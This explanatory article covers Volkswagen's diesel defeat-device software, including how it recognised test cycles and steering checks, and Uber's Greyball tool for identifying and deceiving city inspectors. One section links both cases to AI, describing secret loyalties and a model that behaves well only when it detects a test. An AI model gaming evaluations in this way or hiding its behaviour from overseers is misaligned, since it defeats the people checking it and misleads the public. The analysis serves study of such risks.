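# Volkswagen's emissions defeat devices and Uber's Greyball: covert software approved by company leadership

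## The two companies and the rules they evaded

Volkswagen's diesel emissions fraud and Uber's Greyball program are two cases from the 2010s in which a company used software to mislead its regulators. Volkswagen, the German carmaker, sold diesel cars in the United States whose engine software ran the full pollution controls only during an official test. Uber, the ride-hailing company from San Francisco, tagged city inspectors' accounts and showed them a false version of its app or refused them rides. Both companies could predict or control how officials would see their products.

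The Volkswagen case became public on September 18, 2015, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of violating the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. The violations involved about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. On the road, these cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful exhaust gases. *The New York Times* revealed Greyball on March 3, 2017. Uber then admitted to the city of Portland, Oregon, that it had used the tool against inspectors there in December 2014, according to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017).

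### How a new car gets its certificate

Manufacturers need a certificate of conformity from the EPA to sell a new car in the United States. The best account of how certification worked while Volkswagen was evading the rules is the statement of facts in the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* of January 2017, under which Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies. The company agreed that the facts were true and promised never to contradict them, so the statement is stronger evidence than an accusation.

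A manufacturer applies separately for each model year and each "test group" of vehicles it wants to sell. An authorized representative signs the application, which mainly contains emissions test results and a description of the engine, fuel system and emission controls. In the tests, which follow the published Federal Test Procedures, the car runs through a fixed pattern of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers, while instruments measure its exhaust emissions. The description includes a detailed entry for every "auxiliary emission control device" (AECD), which is any element of the design that senses temperature, speed, engine revolutions, gear or any other parameter in order to switch on, adjust, delay or switch off some part of the emission controls. A few lines of code in the engine computer can be an AECD. Having one is not an offense, but the manufacturer must list it and justify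 it.

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own certificate, called an executive order, separately from the federal system and under standards at least as strict as the EPA's. Manufacturers often deal with both agencies at once. The agencies also rely on each other's work. For example, CARB reviews the on-board diagnostics, which monitor a car's emission controls, and the manufacturer then includes CARB's conclusion in its application to the EPA. Volkswagen's American subsidiary prepared the paperwork for both agencies at an office in Auburn Hills, Michigan.

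When a car is certified, most of what the agencies know comes from the applicant. In the California Air Resources Board (CARB) release *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* of September 2015, which announced the case jointly, the agencies explained that the manufacturer certifies to the EPA that its products will meet the standards. Volkswagen's applications carried a signed statement that, to the best of the group's information and belief, its emission controls would not add to any unreasonable risk to public health beyond what the standards allowed. The EPA and CARB issued the certificates based on what Volkswagen's employees told them. The same paperwork then got the cars through customs, because a label on each engine stated that the car conformed to both agencies' rules.

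Regulators did test cars themselves, but they used standard tests whose driving cycles they had published. Publishing the cycles is reasonable because it lets every manufacturer prepare honestly for the same test. But engineers also know in advance how a car will move during each second of the test.

### What counts as a defeat device

The law separates a legitimate AECD from a defeat device by what the device does in ordinary driving. An AECD becomes a defeat device if it makes the emission controls less effective under conditions that a driver can reasonably expect to meet in normal use, and no exception applies. The Department of Justice gives three exceptions:

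- The Federal Test Procedure substantially includes the conditions in question. The official measurement then already captures the extra pollution.
- The vehicle needs the device to protect it against damage or accident.
- The device does no more than starting the engine requires.

Software that weakens the controls everywhere except in the test cannot meet the first exception, because the test never measures the weak setting. The exception for protecting the vehicle is the one that leaves room for argument. Engines do sometimes need protection from heat or deposits, and the manufacturer knows far more than the agency when judging whether a given control strategy is necessary for that purpose. The agency therefore relies heavily on the manufacturer's duty to disclose, because it can question a poorly justified AECD only if the application lists it.

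This definition does not require intent, but the EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations* summarizes the Clean Air Act as banning the manufacture, sale or installation of any device that intentionally circumvents the standards by bypassing or disabling a required part of the emission controls. A separate clause bans the sale of cars without a valid certificate. Volkswagen was exposed to liability under both, because the EPA would not certify a car with a defeat device.

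Once the EPA designates a vehicle design for investigation, the manufacturer bears the burden of proof. Under a provision that the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces, it must show to the agency's satisfaction that the design contains no strategy that unnecessarily reduces the effectiveness of the emissions controls. This is a heavy burden, but it does little about designs that nobody has thought to suspect.

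### The 2007 limits and Volkswagen's diesel plan

The federal government introduced vehicle emission standards in stages called tiers. Tier II, drawn up in the late 1990s, set far stricter NOx limits than Tier I. Manufacturers had to begin phasing in the new limits for cars and other light vehicles in 2004 and meet them fully by model year 2007. The limits applied only in the United States, so a diesel could be legal to sell in Germany but not in Ohio.

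The timing was bad for Volkswagen. Selling diesel passenger cars to Americans was an important strategic goal, and in 2006 the company's engineers were designing a new 2.0-liter engine, the EA 189, that was central to the effort. The company called the project US'07 internally.

Diesels have particular trouble with NOx. They burn fuel in excess air at high temperature and pressure, which produces a lot of it, and the oxygen left in the exhaust prevents the kind of catalytic converter used in gasoline cars from removing it. The available solutions had drawbacks that customers would notice. Audi, the Volkswagen subsidiary that developed the group's larger 3.0-liter diesel, treated the exhaust with AdBlue, a mixture of urea and water carried in a tank in the car. Using enough of it all the time would have required a bigger tank and a smaller trunk, or more frequent visits to the workshop.

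According to the Department of Justice, managers in Volkswagen's engine development department realized that they could not design a diesel that would both meet the 2007 limits and attract enough American buyers. They could have dropped the project or sold a less attractive car that met the limits. Instead, they had their engineers build software to detect the emissions test. Volkswagen then marketed the cars as "clean diesel" and told customers, dealers and regulators that they met the new, stricter standards.

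### Uber's launches and the inspectors who hailed its cars

Uber's dispute was with city governments over whether it could operate at all. Founded in 2009, the company runs a phone app that passengers use to summon drivers, who use their own cars. American regulators call such a business a transportation network company. Cities had long regulated taxis through permits, driver background checks and vehicle inspections, and many officials thought similar rules should cover Uber. By May 2016 the company operated in 195 US cities and 396 worldwide, according to *Disrupting Democracy* (2016), a critical report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen on Uber's conflicts with eight American local governments.

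Uber grew by entering cities first and negotiating with the authorities later. The *New York Times* reporter Mike Isaac describes the routine in an extract from his book on the company, published as *How Uber Uberfied Us All* (2019). A small team went to a new city, recruited hundreds of drivers, flooded smartphone users with coupons for free rides and built up traffic faster than the local authorities could track it. Once thousands of residents used the service, a mayor who banned it would lose votes. Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive, was open about the strategy being political. Public Citizen quotes him as saying, "We are running a political campaign and the candidate is Uber." He added that a product, unlike a candidate in a democracy, has to win by 98 to 2, not 51 to 49.

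Portland is the best documented example. Uber began service there in December 2014 without permits. The city sent a cease-and-desist letter and sued in state court for a declaration that the service was unlawful. The next day, Uber moved to transfer the case to federal court, and the city then asked the federal judge for an order to stop the service. The dispute ended when Uber agreed to stop operating at 11:59 p.m. on December 21. The city set up a task force, and in April 2015 it let Uber and its competitor Lyft in under a 120-day pilot program. Permanent rules followed at the start of 2016. Uber's method had worked in the sense that the city changed its rules to accommodate the service.

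To enforce the old rules in the meantime, the city needed evidence that particular drivers were carrying paying passengers without a permit. Uber cars look like other private cars, so inspectors tried to find them by hailing rides through the app as customers would. In a sworn statement for the court, one inspector reported hailing four Uber cars outside a downtown concert hall between 5:15 and 5:45 p.m. on Friday, December 5, 2014. Each time, a driver accepted the ride and then cancelled. The city could not explain the pattern at the time.

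The Portland Bureau of Transportation began using the same technique routinely once the pilot program started. In what it calls an on-street field audit, an officer poses as a customer, requests a car, and takes a short ride to observe the driver's behavior and check the driver's credentials and the safety of the vehicle. At the airport, where drivers wait in a holding lot, officers can walk up to them. On the street, they depend on the company's own software to send them a car. A company that knows which accounts belong to inspectors can send them no car, or send only its best drivers. An inspector who gets no car cannot easily tell whether the company blocked the request or had no drivers free. Portland seems to have had some suspicion of this, since its rules for the pilot program expressly prohibited companies from blocking city officials in their apps, almost two years before the public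 learned of Greyball.

### Who held power

German law gives a large company two boards. At Volkswagen AG, the group's parent company in Wolfsburg, the Management Board runs the business and the Supervisory Board appoints its members and oversees them. Employees elect half of the Supervisory Board, as they do at all German companies of this size, and shareholders choose the other half. The company's general counsel signed the guilty plea on the authority of the Management Board and with the consent of the Supervisory Board. The managers called "Supervisor A" to "Supervisor F" in the plea were senior employees who ranked below the Management Board, and they had no connection to the Supervisory Board.

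A few owners controlled the shareholders' half of the Supervisory Board. According to Fortune (2016), Volkswagen's controlling shareholders were the Porsche and Piëch families, both descended from the engineer Ferdinand Porsche, and the German state of Lower Saxony, where Wolfsburg is located. The families held more than half of the votes through a holding company, and the state held about a fifth. They had direct influence on appointments and had intended Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive, to become chairman of the Supervisory Board. When the scandal forced him to resign, they instead made Hans Dieter Pötsch, until then the company's finance chief, chairman. The choice of such a senior insider immediately drew suspicion.

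In 2014 Uber was a private company with one board, and its founders and early investors held much of the power because their shares carried extra votes. Kalanick, a co-founder and the chief executive, had something close to control in practice, but the common description of him as having voting control overstates his share of the votes. Benchmark, a venture capital firm that had backed Uber early, put that share at about 16 percent when it sued him in August 2017. He had allies among the other founding shareholders, and in June 2016, 18 months after the Portland launch, he gained the right to fill three additional board seats on his own. His power was still limited, and he resigned as chief executive in June 2017 when several large investors demanded it.

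### Why writers on AI cite these cases

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) defines an AI model as having a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to the people who operate, audit or use it. One possible beneficiary is an executive of the company that builds the model. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that senior leaders face weaker checks than other insiders because they can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite Volkswagen, along with the frauds at the blood-testing company Theranos and the energy company Enron, as precedents for the danger of such unaccountable power. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, compares Volkswagen's diesel software to a model that behaves well only when it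 detects a test, whether or not anyone intended that behavior. Uber's place in the argument is less established, and Banerjee and Aarne do not mention it. However, within a week of the *Times* story about Greyball, the law professor Ryan Calo told Fortune (2017) that Uber's tool was like Volkswagen's software, a deception built into a system away from public view. Unlike the diesel software, Greyball was used to deceive selected individuals, a difference that matters for AI models.

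## How Volkswagen's software recognized an emissions test

A modern diesel engine depends on a computer called the engine control unit. It continuously reads sensors, calculates how much fuel to inject and when, and adjusts the valves and injectors. Every car in the Volkswagen case used a unit from the EDC17 family, made by the German supplier Bosch. For ordinary reasons, the EDC17 measures the car's speed, the air pressure, the temperatures of the coolant, oil and fuel, the positions of the pedals and the selected gear. Volkswagen's engineers could therefore detect a test using signals the computer already had.

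The statement of facts in Volkswagen's guilty plea only outlines how the software detected a test. Most of the public detail comes from computer scientists in Bochum and San Diego. In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed the logic from firmware images, which are copies of the program and data inside the control unit, and from Bosch's function sheets, which are block diagrams of each part of the program. Car enthusiasts who modify their engines had been trading the function sheets online. The researchers could not be certain that the sheets were authentic, but they found no signs of tampering, and the key parts matched the code in the firmware.

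Bosch wrote the control unit's code, and Volkswagen adapted it to each model by setting constants, such as thresholds and curves. The researchers found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the code, and concluded that Bosch had created the test-recognition function and Volkswagen had enabled it. The Department of Justice instead attributes the design to Volkswagen employees and to an engineering company in Berlin that Volkswagen half owned. Both accounts can be true, because the function could not recognize a particular test until someone filled in the curves for it. Setting the constants was also enough to bring a carmaker under the disclosure rules. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Amended Complaint* (2016), those rules cover a car's calibrations as well as its software.

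### Ruling out a test

One block of the program produced a signal that was 1 if the car might be in a test and 0 if it was not. The block's German label, which suggests noise control, translates as "customer-specific acoustic condition", where the customer was Volkswagen.

The signal went to 1 when the engine started if a few conditions held. In one version the researchers examined, the coolant, fuel and oil each had to be between −50 and 140 °C, and the air pressure had to be at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at an altitude of 2,000 meters. Almost any start met these conditions, so nearly every drive began in test mode, and the rest of the logic served to switch that mode off.

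This default made sense because missing a real test was much worse for Volkswagen than mistaking an ordinary drive for one. If the software missed a test, the car would fail and regulators would start asking questions, whereas a false detection only made the car run clean for a while, with some extra fuel use and wear. General Motors had relied on the same difference in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Official tests then ran with the air conditioning off, so a Cadillac with its air conditioning on could not be in a test. When the air conditioning was on, the engine computer switched to a richer fuel mixture, which prevented stalling but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

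In Volkswagen's software, two simple conditions could end test mode. Either a set time had passed since the driver first pressed the accelerator beyond a threshold, or the engine had turned more than a set number of times. Starting with an image from May 2007, the researchers also found a far more precise check, which compared the car's progress with the published test cycles:

1. A clock started when the car first exceeded a set speed, and the computer kept a running total of the distance covered.
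2. For each stored test profile, the computer looked up two distances for the current moment: the shortest and the longest that a car following that test should have covered by then.
3. If the actual distance lay outside this range, the computer struck out the profile for the rest of the drive, even if the car later came back into range.
4. Once the computer had struck out every profile, the signal dropped to 0 and the car switched to its road settings.

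Let *d*(*t*) be the distance covered by time *t*, and let *L*(*t*) and *U*(*t*) be the lower and upper curves of one profile. The profile still matches if *L*(*t*) ≤ *d*(*t*) ≤ *U*(*t*) has held at every moment so far. The software can be in test mode only if at least one profile still matches.

The gap between the curves allowed for imprecise driving, since no driver in a laboratory follows the prescribed speeds exactly. The main American cycle, the Federal Test Procedure, covers 11.04 miles in 1,877 seconds, an average of 21.2 miles per hour. A car traveling at a steady 65 miles per hour on a highway covers that distance in about ten minutes, and its distance rises above the upper curve well before then. If a car is stuck in traffic, its distance eventually falls below the lower curve.

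Firmware for a Passat from December 2014 had separate profiles matching the main American test cycle, the highway fuel-economy cycle, two supplementary American cycles, a Californian one and several European ones. Some of the profiles the researchers collected ended shortly before the official test did, when any extra pollution would probably not have affected the result.

### What test mode cost

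Many parts of the engine program used one set of values when the signal was 1 and another when it was 0. For example, the computer corrected the amount of fuel in the pilot injection, a small early dose that makes combustion quieter, by a constant in test mode and by an amount that varied with engine speed on the road. Changes to the emission controls affected NOx more, and all of these controls had drawbacks if they ran at full strength all the time.

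Exhaust gas recirculation sends part of the exhaust back into the engine, which greatly reduces NOx but produces more soot. A filter catches the soot and has to burn it off about every 500 kilometers, which takes 10 to 15 minutes and requires very hot exhaust. More recirculation therefore wears out the filter faster. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter could last only 50,000 miles at normal load, but the standard required 120,000. Reducing recirculation on the road protected the filter but increased NOx emissions.

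Many of the 2.0-liter cars also had a NOx trap, a catalyst that stores NOx. The trap fills up within 30 to 300 seconds, and NOx then passes straight through until the engine empties it by running on a fuel-rich mixture for 2 to 10 seconds. Each regeneration burns extra fuel and adds soot, so frequent regeneration lowers the car's mileage and puts more soot in the filter. Sulfur also accumulates in the trap, and the engine has to clear it out separately. According to DieselNet, an information service on diesel emissions, the software did not properly clear either the NOx or the sulfur on the road.

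Newer 2.0-liter cars and all the 3.0-liter ones injected urea into the exhaust, where a catalyst used it to break down NOx. This method is more effective than a trap, but the software injected too little urea in normal driving. That saved urea and trunk space, whereas the software in cars with a trap saved fuel.

The federal standard for these cars was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, so a car that just met it would emit 0.84 kilograms over 12,000 miles, roughly a year's driving. Volkswagen admitted that its cars sometimes emitted 35 times the limit on the road. At that rate, a car would emit 29.4 kilograms over the same distance, about 28.6 kilograms more.

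This is the high end of the range that Volkswagen admitted, and cars did not always emit that much. The Maryland Department of the Environment's *Complaint for Civil Penalties* used an early estimate of more than 45,000 tons of excess NOx from nearly 600,000 cars nationwide, or about 68 kilograms per car. A car at the high end would produce that amount in a little under two and a half years. Since the first of these cars were from model year 2009, the estimate does not require every car to have emitted at that rate all the time.

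### From Audi's acoustic function to the American cars

The idea came from Audi, and it seems to have begun as a way to make engines quieter. New York alleged in its suit that the work dated back to 1999, as Fortune (2016) reported. According to the suit, Audi's engineers were developing 3.0-liter V6 diesels for Europe and found a way to remove the clattering noise that diesels make at start-up, but the fix pushed the cars over European emissions limits. Audi allegedly solved this problem with defeat device software, which it called the "Acoustic Function" and used in European diesels from 2004 to 2008. Volkswagen did admit in its guilty plea that its engineers had borrowed the concept from Audi.

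They did so in 2006, while designing the 2.0-liter engine for the American market. In an email on May 17 of that year, one of the engineers told colleagues that the acoustic function was "nearly always activated" in the current data for the American project. The engineer called this pure cycle-beating, the industry's term for detecting and evading a test, and wrote that Volkswagen could "absolutely not" use the function in that form. Managers went ahead with the software despite the warning.

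Bosch's function sheets may explain why the function was nearly always on. In the sheets from 2005 and 2006, the acoustic condition contained no test profiles, so only the simple time and revolution limits could switch the function off. The function also affected little besides fuel injection. Later sheets show that by May 2007 it checked five test profiles. By early 2008 it could also change the handling of the soot filter and the air system, which includes exhaust gas recirculation. A version from May 2008 added the urea system. By early 2009 the function checked seven profiles, and at least nine subsystems referred to it. Later firmware checked ten profiles.

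Bosch's sheets cover engines for several markets, so they do not show exactly when the American cars changed, but the order of the changes fits the American history. Volkswagen needed a function that would cover every official test and still switch off reliably on the road, and adding profiles achieved both.

The first generation of the American 2.0-liter engine went on sale with model year 2009, and the second followed in about 2011. Older cars relied on the NOx trap and newer ones on urea. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted to regulators that the third generation, from model year 2015, also had the software. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, all three generations had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests. Volkswagen thus kept the defeat device even after switching to urea, which is the better technology.

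### The hardware failures of 2012

Around 2012, parts began to fail in some American customers' 2.0-liter cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road. The cars were not designed to run in that mode for long, and the engineers thought the added stress on the exhaust system was causing the failures. The plea presents this as a hypothesis. It is plausible because the software began nearly every drive in test mode, so any trip that resembled a test would keep the full controls running.

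The engineers improved the test recognition in two ways instead of making the parts strong enough for the clean settings. First, they reversed the default, so the car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when the software recognized a test. This reduced wear but increased the risk that the car would stay in road mode during a real test. Second, they made recognition more reliable by activating a check on the steering wheel. Nobody needs to turn the wheel on a dynamometer, but a driver on a real road would have to steer even if the car's speeds happened to match a test's.

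In April 2013, Volkswagen authorized the steering check, which made the defeat device more precise. The company put it in new cars, and in about 2014 workshops added it to existing cars through software updates during maintenance. Customers were told the updates were an improvement.

Contag and colleagues found the steering check in four firmware images for the Passat, all apparently released on December 3, 2014, and reconstructed how it worked. If the driver turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees from center for a full second, the computer ruled out the profile. The check applied to only three of the ten profiles, which were much looser than the rest; one fit ten different test cycles. On distance and time alone, such a loose profile would have matched many ordinary trips. The steering check let Volkswagen cover more tests without wearing out its customers' cars.

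### The separate device in the 3.0-liter engines

Audi's 3.0-liter V6, used in larger cars such as the Volkswagen Touareg, the Audi Q7 and the Porsche Cayenne, had its own defeat device. The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Fitted Defeat Device to 3-liter Diesel SUVs, Sedans* (2015) summarizes the EPA's November 2015 account of it, which describes a mode called "temperature conditioning". When the software detected a test, it changed the injection timing, the fuel pressure and the rate of exhaust gas recirculation to make the exhaust hotter. This warmed the catalyst that works with the urea, which removes more NOx when warm.

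The mode lasted through the initial phases of the federal test, which take 1,370 seconds, and ended one second later, according to the agency's announcement, which ScienceBlog reprinted. Engine protection could hardly explain that timing.

Audi's engineers also had the cars inject more urea during a test than in normal driving. In November 2015, Audi admitted that it had not disclosed three auxiliary emission control devices and accepted that one of them was a defeat device. In May 2016, it disclosed further elements of two of the devices, which affected urea dosing, and in July it conceded that parts of two of them met the legal definition of a defeat device.

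On the road the 3.0-liter cars emitted up to nine times the NOx limit, according to the EPA, or up to about 7.6 kilograms over the same 12,000 miles. The 3.0-liter device was therefore far less harmful per car than the 2.0-liter one, but it served the same purpose, letting the cars pass the test without Audi designing them for the urea they needed.

### What the firmware study found

To find out how widely Volkswagen had used the 2.0-liter logic, Contag and colleagues wrote CurveDiff, a program that searches firmware for it automatically. CurveDiff uses static analysis, which examines the machine code without running it, because the researchers could not easily run the firmware outside a real control unit.

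To check each profile, the engine program has to look up two curves at the same moment and compare both results with the same distance. CurveDiff searches for this structure by finding every curve lookup in a firmware image and pairing lookups that take the same time value, use different curves and feed into one comparison. It then extracts the two curves and tests them against the official cycles. The cycles list speeds, so CurveDiff adds them up over time to get distances and checks whether those distances lie between the curves. It ignores the last tenth of a cycle because some profiles stop early. A match is strong evidence of intent because it does not depend on what anyone called the function, and a pair of curves that closely follows a government test is hard to explain as a coincidence.

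The researchers ran CurveDiff on 963 firmware images for Volkswagen Group cars, most from the company's portal for repair shops and the rest from the tuning scene. It finished analyzing 924 of them, taking less than two minutes each on average. It flagged 406, or 44 percent, and 333 of these had at least one active profile. The other 73 had curves that no drive could match. In at least 247 of the flagged images, the signal changed the settings for exhaust gas recirculation.

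The flagged images cover more than a dozen models and date from 2009 to October 2016, more than a year after the scandal broke. Most contain only European test cycles, so Volkswagen did not limit the logic to the American market.

The 44 percent is a share of the images the researchers collected, not of cars on the road. The researchers call the flagged functions potential defeat devices because finding the profile check does not prove that a particular car polluted more outside the laboratory. They confirmed the effect automatically only for exhaust gas recirculation and barely examined urea dosing, so the study largely omits the 3.0-liter device.

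Even so, the study succeeded where laboratory testing had failed for years. A test on rollers measures only the exhaust the car produces in test mode, so repeating it gives the same clean result. "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore," Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, said in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*.

Code analysis with CurveDiff would also have missed the Fiat 500X, which used the same Bosch control unit but had no profile check. Reading the car's function sheet by hand, the researchers found two sets of rules for regenerating the NOx trap, labeled "homologation cycle" (homologation is official approval for sale) and "real driving". The homologation rules applied only for the first 1,600 seconds after the engine started, just under 27 minutes. After that the trap regenerated less often. Fiat Chrysler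 had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test. A timer does not need to detect one, because the European approval test took less than 1,600 seconds.

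## How Greyball identified officials and hid cars from them

Greyball ran inside Uber's own systems, and its code has never become public, whereas researchers could examine Volkswagen's software because every car carried a copy. Portland subpoenaed records about Greyball in 2017 but received them under a nondisclosure agreement. When journalists requested the records, the county's district attorney, Rod Underhill, ruled that they were trade secrets because they could show a competitor how Uber's technology worked (Monahan, 2017, *District Attorney Rod Underhill Rules Uber's Greyball Technology and Playbook Are a Trade Secret*).

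The public therefore knows about Greyball from people and documents. The fullest account is The New York Times' *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide* (2017), by Mike Isaac. Four current and former Uber employees described the tool to him anonymously and gave him documents. Leaked company files added detail in 2022, and Uber has admitted some facts to Portland and an Australian court.

### Picking out the officials

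When Uber entered a city, it appointed a general manager, whose job included spotting enforcement officers. According to The New York Times, employees could use at least a dozen signals to judge whether a new user was an ordinary rider or probably a city official.

In one method, employees drew a geofence, a boundary on a digital map, around government offices and watched for people nearby who kept opening and closing the app. Uber called this "eyeballing". Ordinary riders mostly open the app to order a car, so someone who repeatedly checks the map from a city office may be monitoring the service.

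Employees also checked whether a rider's credit card was tied to an institution such as a police credit union. Agencies planning large stings sometimes bought dozens of phones to create new accounts. Officials on small budgets often bought the cheapest models, so Uber employees went to local electronics stores to look up those phones' device numbers. If these clues were inconclusive, employees searched social media and other information online.

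*Uber used Greyball fake app to evade police across Europe, leak reveals* (Davies and Bhuiyan, 2022) supports parts of this account with evidence from the Uber Files, internal documents leaked to the Guardian. A 2015 presentation on Uber's experience in Brussels, marked "war stories", advised employees to check "eyeballs" and compare users' details with places such as police stations.

The evidence on payment cards in Europe is weaker. In an October 2014 email, Pierre-Dimitri Gore-Coty, then Uber's head for western Europe, wrote that chief executive Travis Kalanick wanted employees to "access cardholder details". Uber later said it could find no evidence that employees had accessed these details to identify people for Greyball. Gore-Coty said he had discussed the idea but did not know whether anyone had carried it out.

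In its *Second Further Amended Defence* (2023), filed in a group lawsuit in the Supreme Court of Victoria, Uber admitted that its Australian subsidiary had also used trip data to identify rides taken by suspected enforcement officers. In *Uber Uses Ubiquitous Surveillance to Identify and Block Regulators*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2017) saw a precedent for Uber's methods in the US National Security Agency surveillance that Edward Snowden had exposed. He wrote that the technology had become cheap enough for companies to use, as he had predicted.

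### What the tag did

Once employees decided a user was an official, they tagged the account with a small piece of code that read "Greyball" followed by a string of numbers. The tag stayed on the account until someone removed it.

In its Australian defense, Uber described how an ordinary ride works. The rider opens the app, sees a map of nearby cars, confirms a pickup address and requests a ride. The system offers the request to the nearest driver and, if that driver declines, to others nearby until one accepts. The rider then sees the driver's name, photograph and registration plate. An inspector whose request reached a real driver could therefore collect useful evidence before the car arrived.

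Greyball could interfere at several points in this sequence:

- **The map.** Uber could show the tagged user a fake version of the app with "ghost cars", which did not correspond to any real vehicles, or show that no cars were available.
- **The request.** Uber could refuse the ride.
- **The ride itself.** If a driver picked up a tagged officer by accident, Uber sometimes called the driver with instructions to end the trip.

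The ghost cars were more deceptive than an empty map, which might have made an inspector suspicious in a city center on a busy evening. The moving cars suggested that the service was running normally and that the inspector was just unlucky.

Uber could also apply the fake view to a whole area, using a geofence. According to Davies and Bhuiyan, everyone inside the geofence would see it, so Uber did not have to work out who was an official. After Danish transport authorities opened an investigation in January 2015, an Uber employee in Denmark outlined a plan for "blackout geofences around main police stations".

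### Erich England's attempts in Portland

Shortly after Uber launched in Portland, a code enforcement inspector named Erich England tried to hail a car downtown in a sting that was recorded on video. The New York Times reported that Uber had already tagged England and his colleagues as city officials, and that some of the cars on their screens were fake. The drivers they hailed quickly cancelled, and England did not catch an Uber that day.

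He was probably also the inspector who swore that four drivers had cancelled on him outside a concert hall on December 5, the day of the launch. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's audit did not name the inspector, but noted that the *Times* article had featured his statement.

The bureau's audit also includes figures that Uber supplied in 2017. Between December 5 and 19, Uber tagged 17 accounts, 16 of them belonging to government officials, and refused 29 ride requests, which came from three of the 17 accounts. According to the Portland Mercury, one account made 26 of those requests, so the other two made three between them. If the inspector at the concert hall used a single account and Uber's records include the four cancellations, that account must be the one with 26 requests.

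The first of those cancellations came on the day Uber launched, so Uber must have identified the inspector before the launch or within hours of it. The other 14 tagged users had no refused requests, so Uber must have identified them in some other way, as one would expect with signals such as eyeballing that do not depend on ordering a ride.

Willamette Week (2017) reported that inspectors could tell Uber was evading them but did not know how. Some drivers were also cautious on their own account. That December, a Digital Trends reporter took a ride with a driver who had first driven past to check where he had come from and who he was standing with. The driver risked a fine of at least $2,250 and the loss of his car. Some of the stings in Portland may therefore have failed because of nervous drivers rather than Greyball.

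Even with Greyball, Uber faced $67,750 in fines by the time it suspended service on December 21, according to McIntosh (2015). But Uber only had to keep its drivers on the road for a short time, because the mayor promised new rules thirteen days after the launch.

### VTOS and the tool's other uses

Greyball was one tool in a larger program called VTOS, short for "violation of terms of service", which Uber created to find people it thought were misusing or targeting its service. Uber singled people out for reasons set by VTOS and used Greyball to change what they saw.

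The display technology had harmless uses too. Joe Sullivan, then Uber's chief security officer, described it as a way to hide the standard view of a city from an individual rider and show a different one. In *An update on "greyballing"*, Sullivan (2017) said that Uber had also used it for marketing promotions and to let employees test new features. The Portland Mercury reported that Uber's lawyer Thomas Perrelli told Portland the technology could change the look of the cars on the map to match local sports teams. Many companies show different users different versions of an app, but the version Greyball showed officials was false, and Uber showed it to them because they were officials.

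Uber used VTOS for purposes ranging from fraud prevention to the physical safety of drivers. In France, India and Kenya, taxi companies and workers had attacked Uber drivers, and Uber used Greyball to scramble the drivers' locations so competitors could not find them. Uber told The New York Times that this was still the tool's main purpose. Employees said Uber's engineers later saw that the same methods would work against law enforcement. After testing the tool, the engineers wrote a playbook of tactics and sent it to general managers in more than a dozen countries. Uber's legal team approved Greyball.

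In its public statement on VTOS, Uber listed the program's targets as people who wanted to harm drivers, competitors trying to disrupt its operations, and "opponents who collude with officials" on stings. The program could therefore cover an inspector posing as a customer as well as an attacker or a fraudster.

In April 2017, Portland city commissioner Dan Saltzman said that Uber had seemed to indicate it had no Greyball playbook, and that he was skeptical (Willamette Week, *Uber Declined to Provide "Greyball" Playbook or Software as Part of City Investigation*, 2017). The city then subpoenaed Uber, and in September Saltzman said the company had provided the requested information (Monahan, *City of Portland Concludes Investigation of Uber Without Any Findings of Further Wrongdoing*, 2017). The records stayed secret, so the public cannot check whether they included a playbook. The Brussels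 presentation that leaked five years later contained instructions for using Greyball, so written guidance existed in at least one market.

In March 2017, Sullivan announced that Uber would stop using Greyball against local regulators, but said the ban would take time to enforce fully because of how the company's systems were configured. This is plausible if Uber used the same mechanism for promotions, driver safety and evading inspectors, since turning it off would have disabled all three.

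### Where Uber used it

The evidence varies greatly by place and is strongest for Portland, where Uber admitted the conduct and supplied numbers. The Uber Files are also good evidence because they contain what employees wrote to each other at the time. The *Times* based its list on interviews and documents but did not specify which supported each place.

| Place | Basis for the report | What it establishes |
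|---|---|---|
| Portland | Uber's admission to the city | 17 accounts tagged and 29 requests refused in December 2014 |
| Belgium, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain | Leaked documents, reported by Davies and Bhuiyan | Use of Greyball, with instructions surviving from Brussels |
| Russia, Bulgaria | Leaked staff discussions, reported by Davies and Bhuiyan | Employees discussed having used it to evade enforcement |
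| Rio de Janeiro | Leaked documents, reported by Davies and Bhuiyan | Use to protect drivers from violence by taxi drivers |
| Boston, Las Vegas, Paris, China, South Korea | Employees and documents, reported by The New York Times | Use to evade the authorities, with no details for each place |
| Australia | The same *Times* report, and Uber's court defense | Uber admitted identifying suspected officers' trips |

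In Australia, Uber admitted that its group had developed tools from about 2014 that "could, if used" do the kinds of things the plaintiffs described, but it did not concede that anyone had used the tools there.

It is doubtful that Uber used Greyball in Italy. The Benton Institute's *How Uber Used Secret Greyball Tool to Deceive Authorities Worldwide* reproduces what seems to be an early version of the *Times* article, which lists Italy, and Fortune (2017) repeated the claim that September. The later text of the article omits Italy. The evidence for New York's Hudson Valley is even weaker. *Uber Has Reportedly Evaded Authorities With a Secret Program* (Vanian, 2017) quotes a taxi industry group saying there was "reason to believe" Uber had used the technology there, but the group cited only reports of illegal trips. Uber denies ever misusing Greyball in the United Kingdom.

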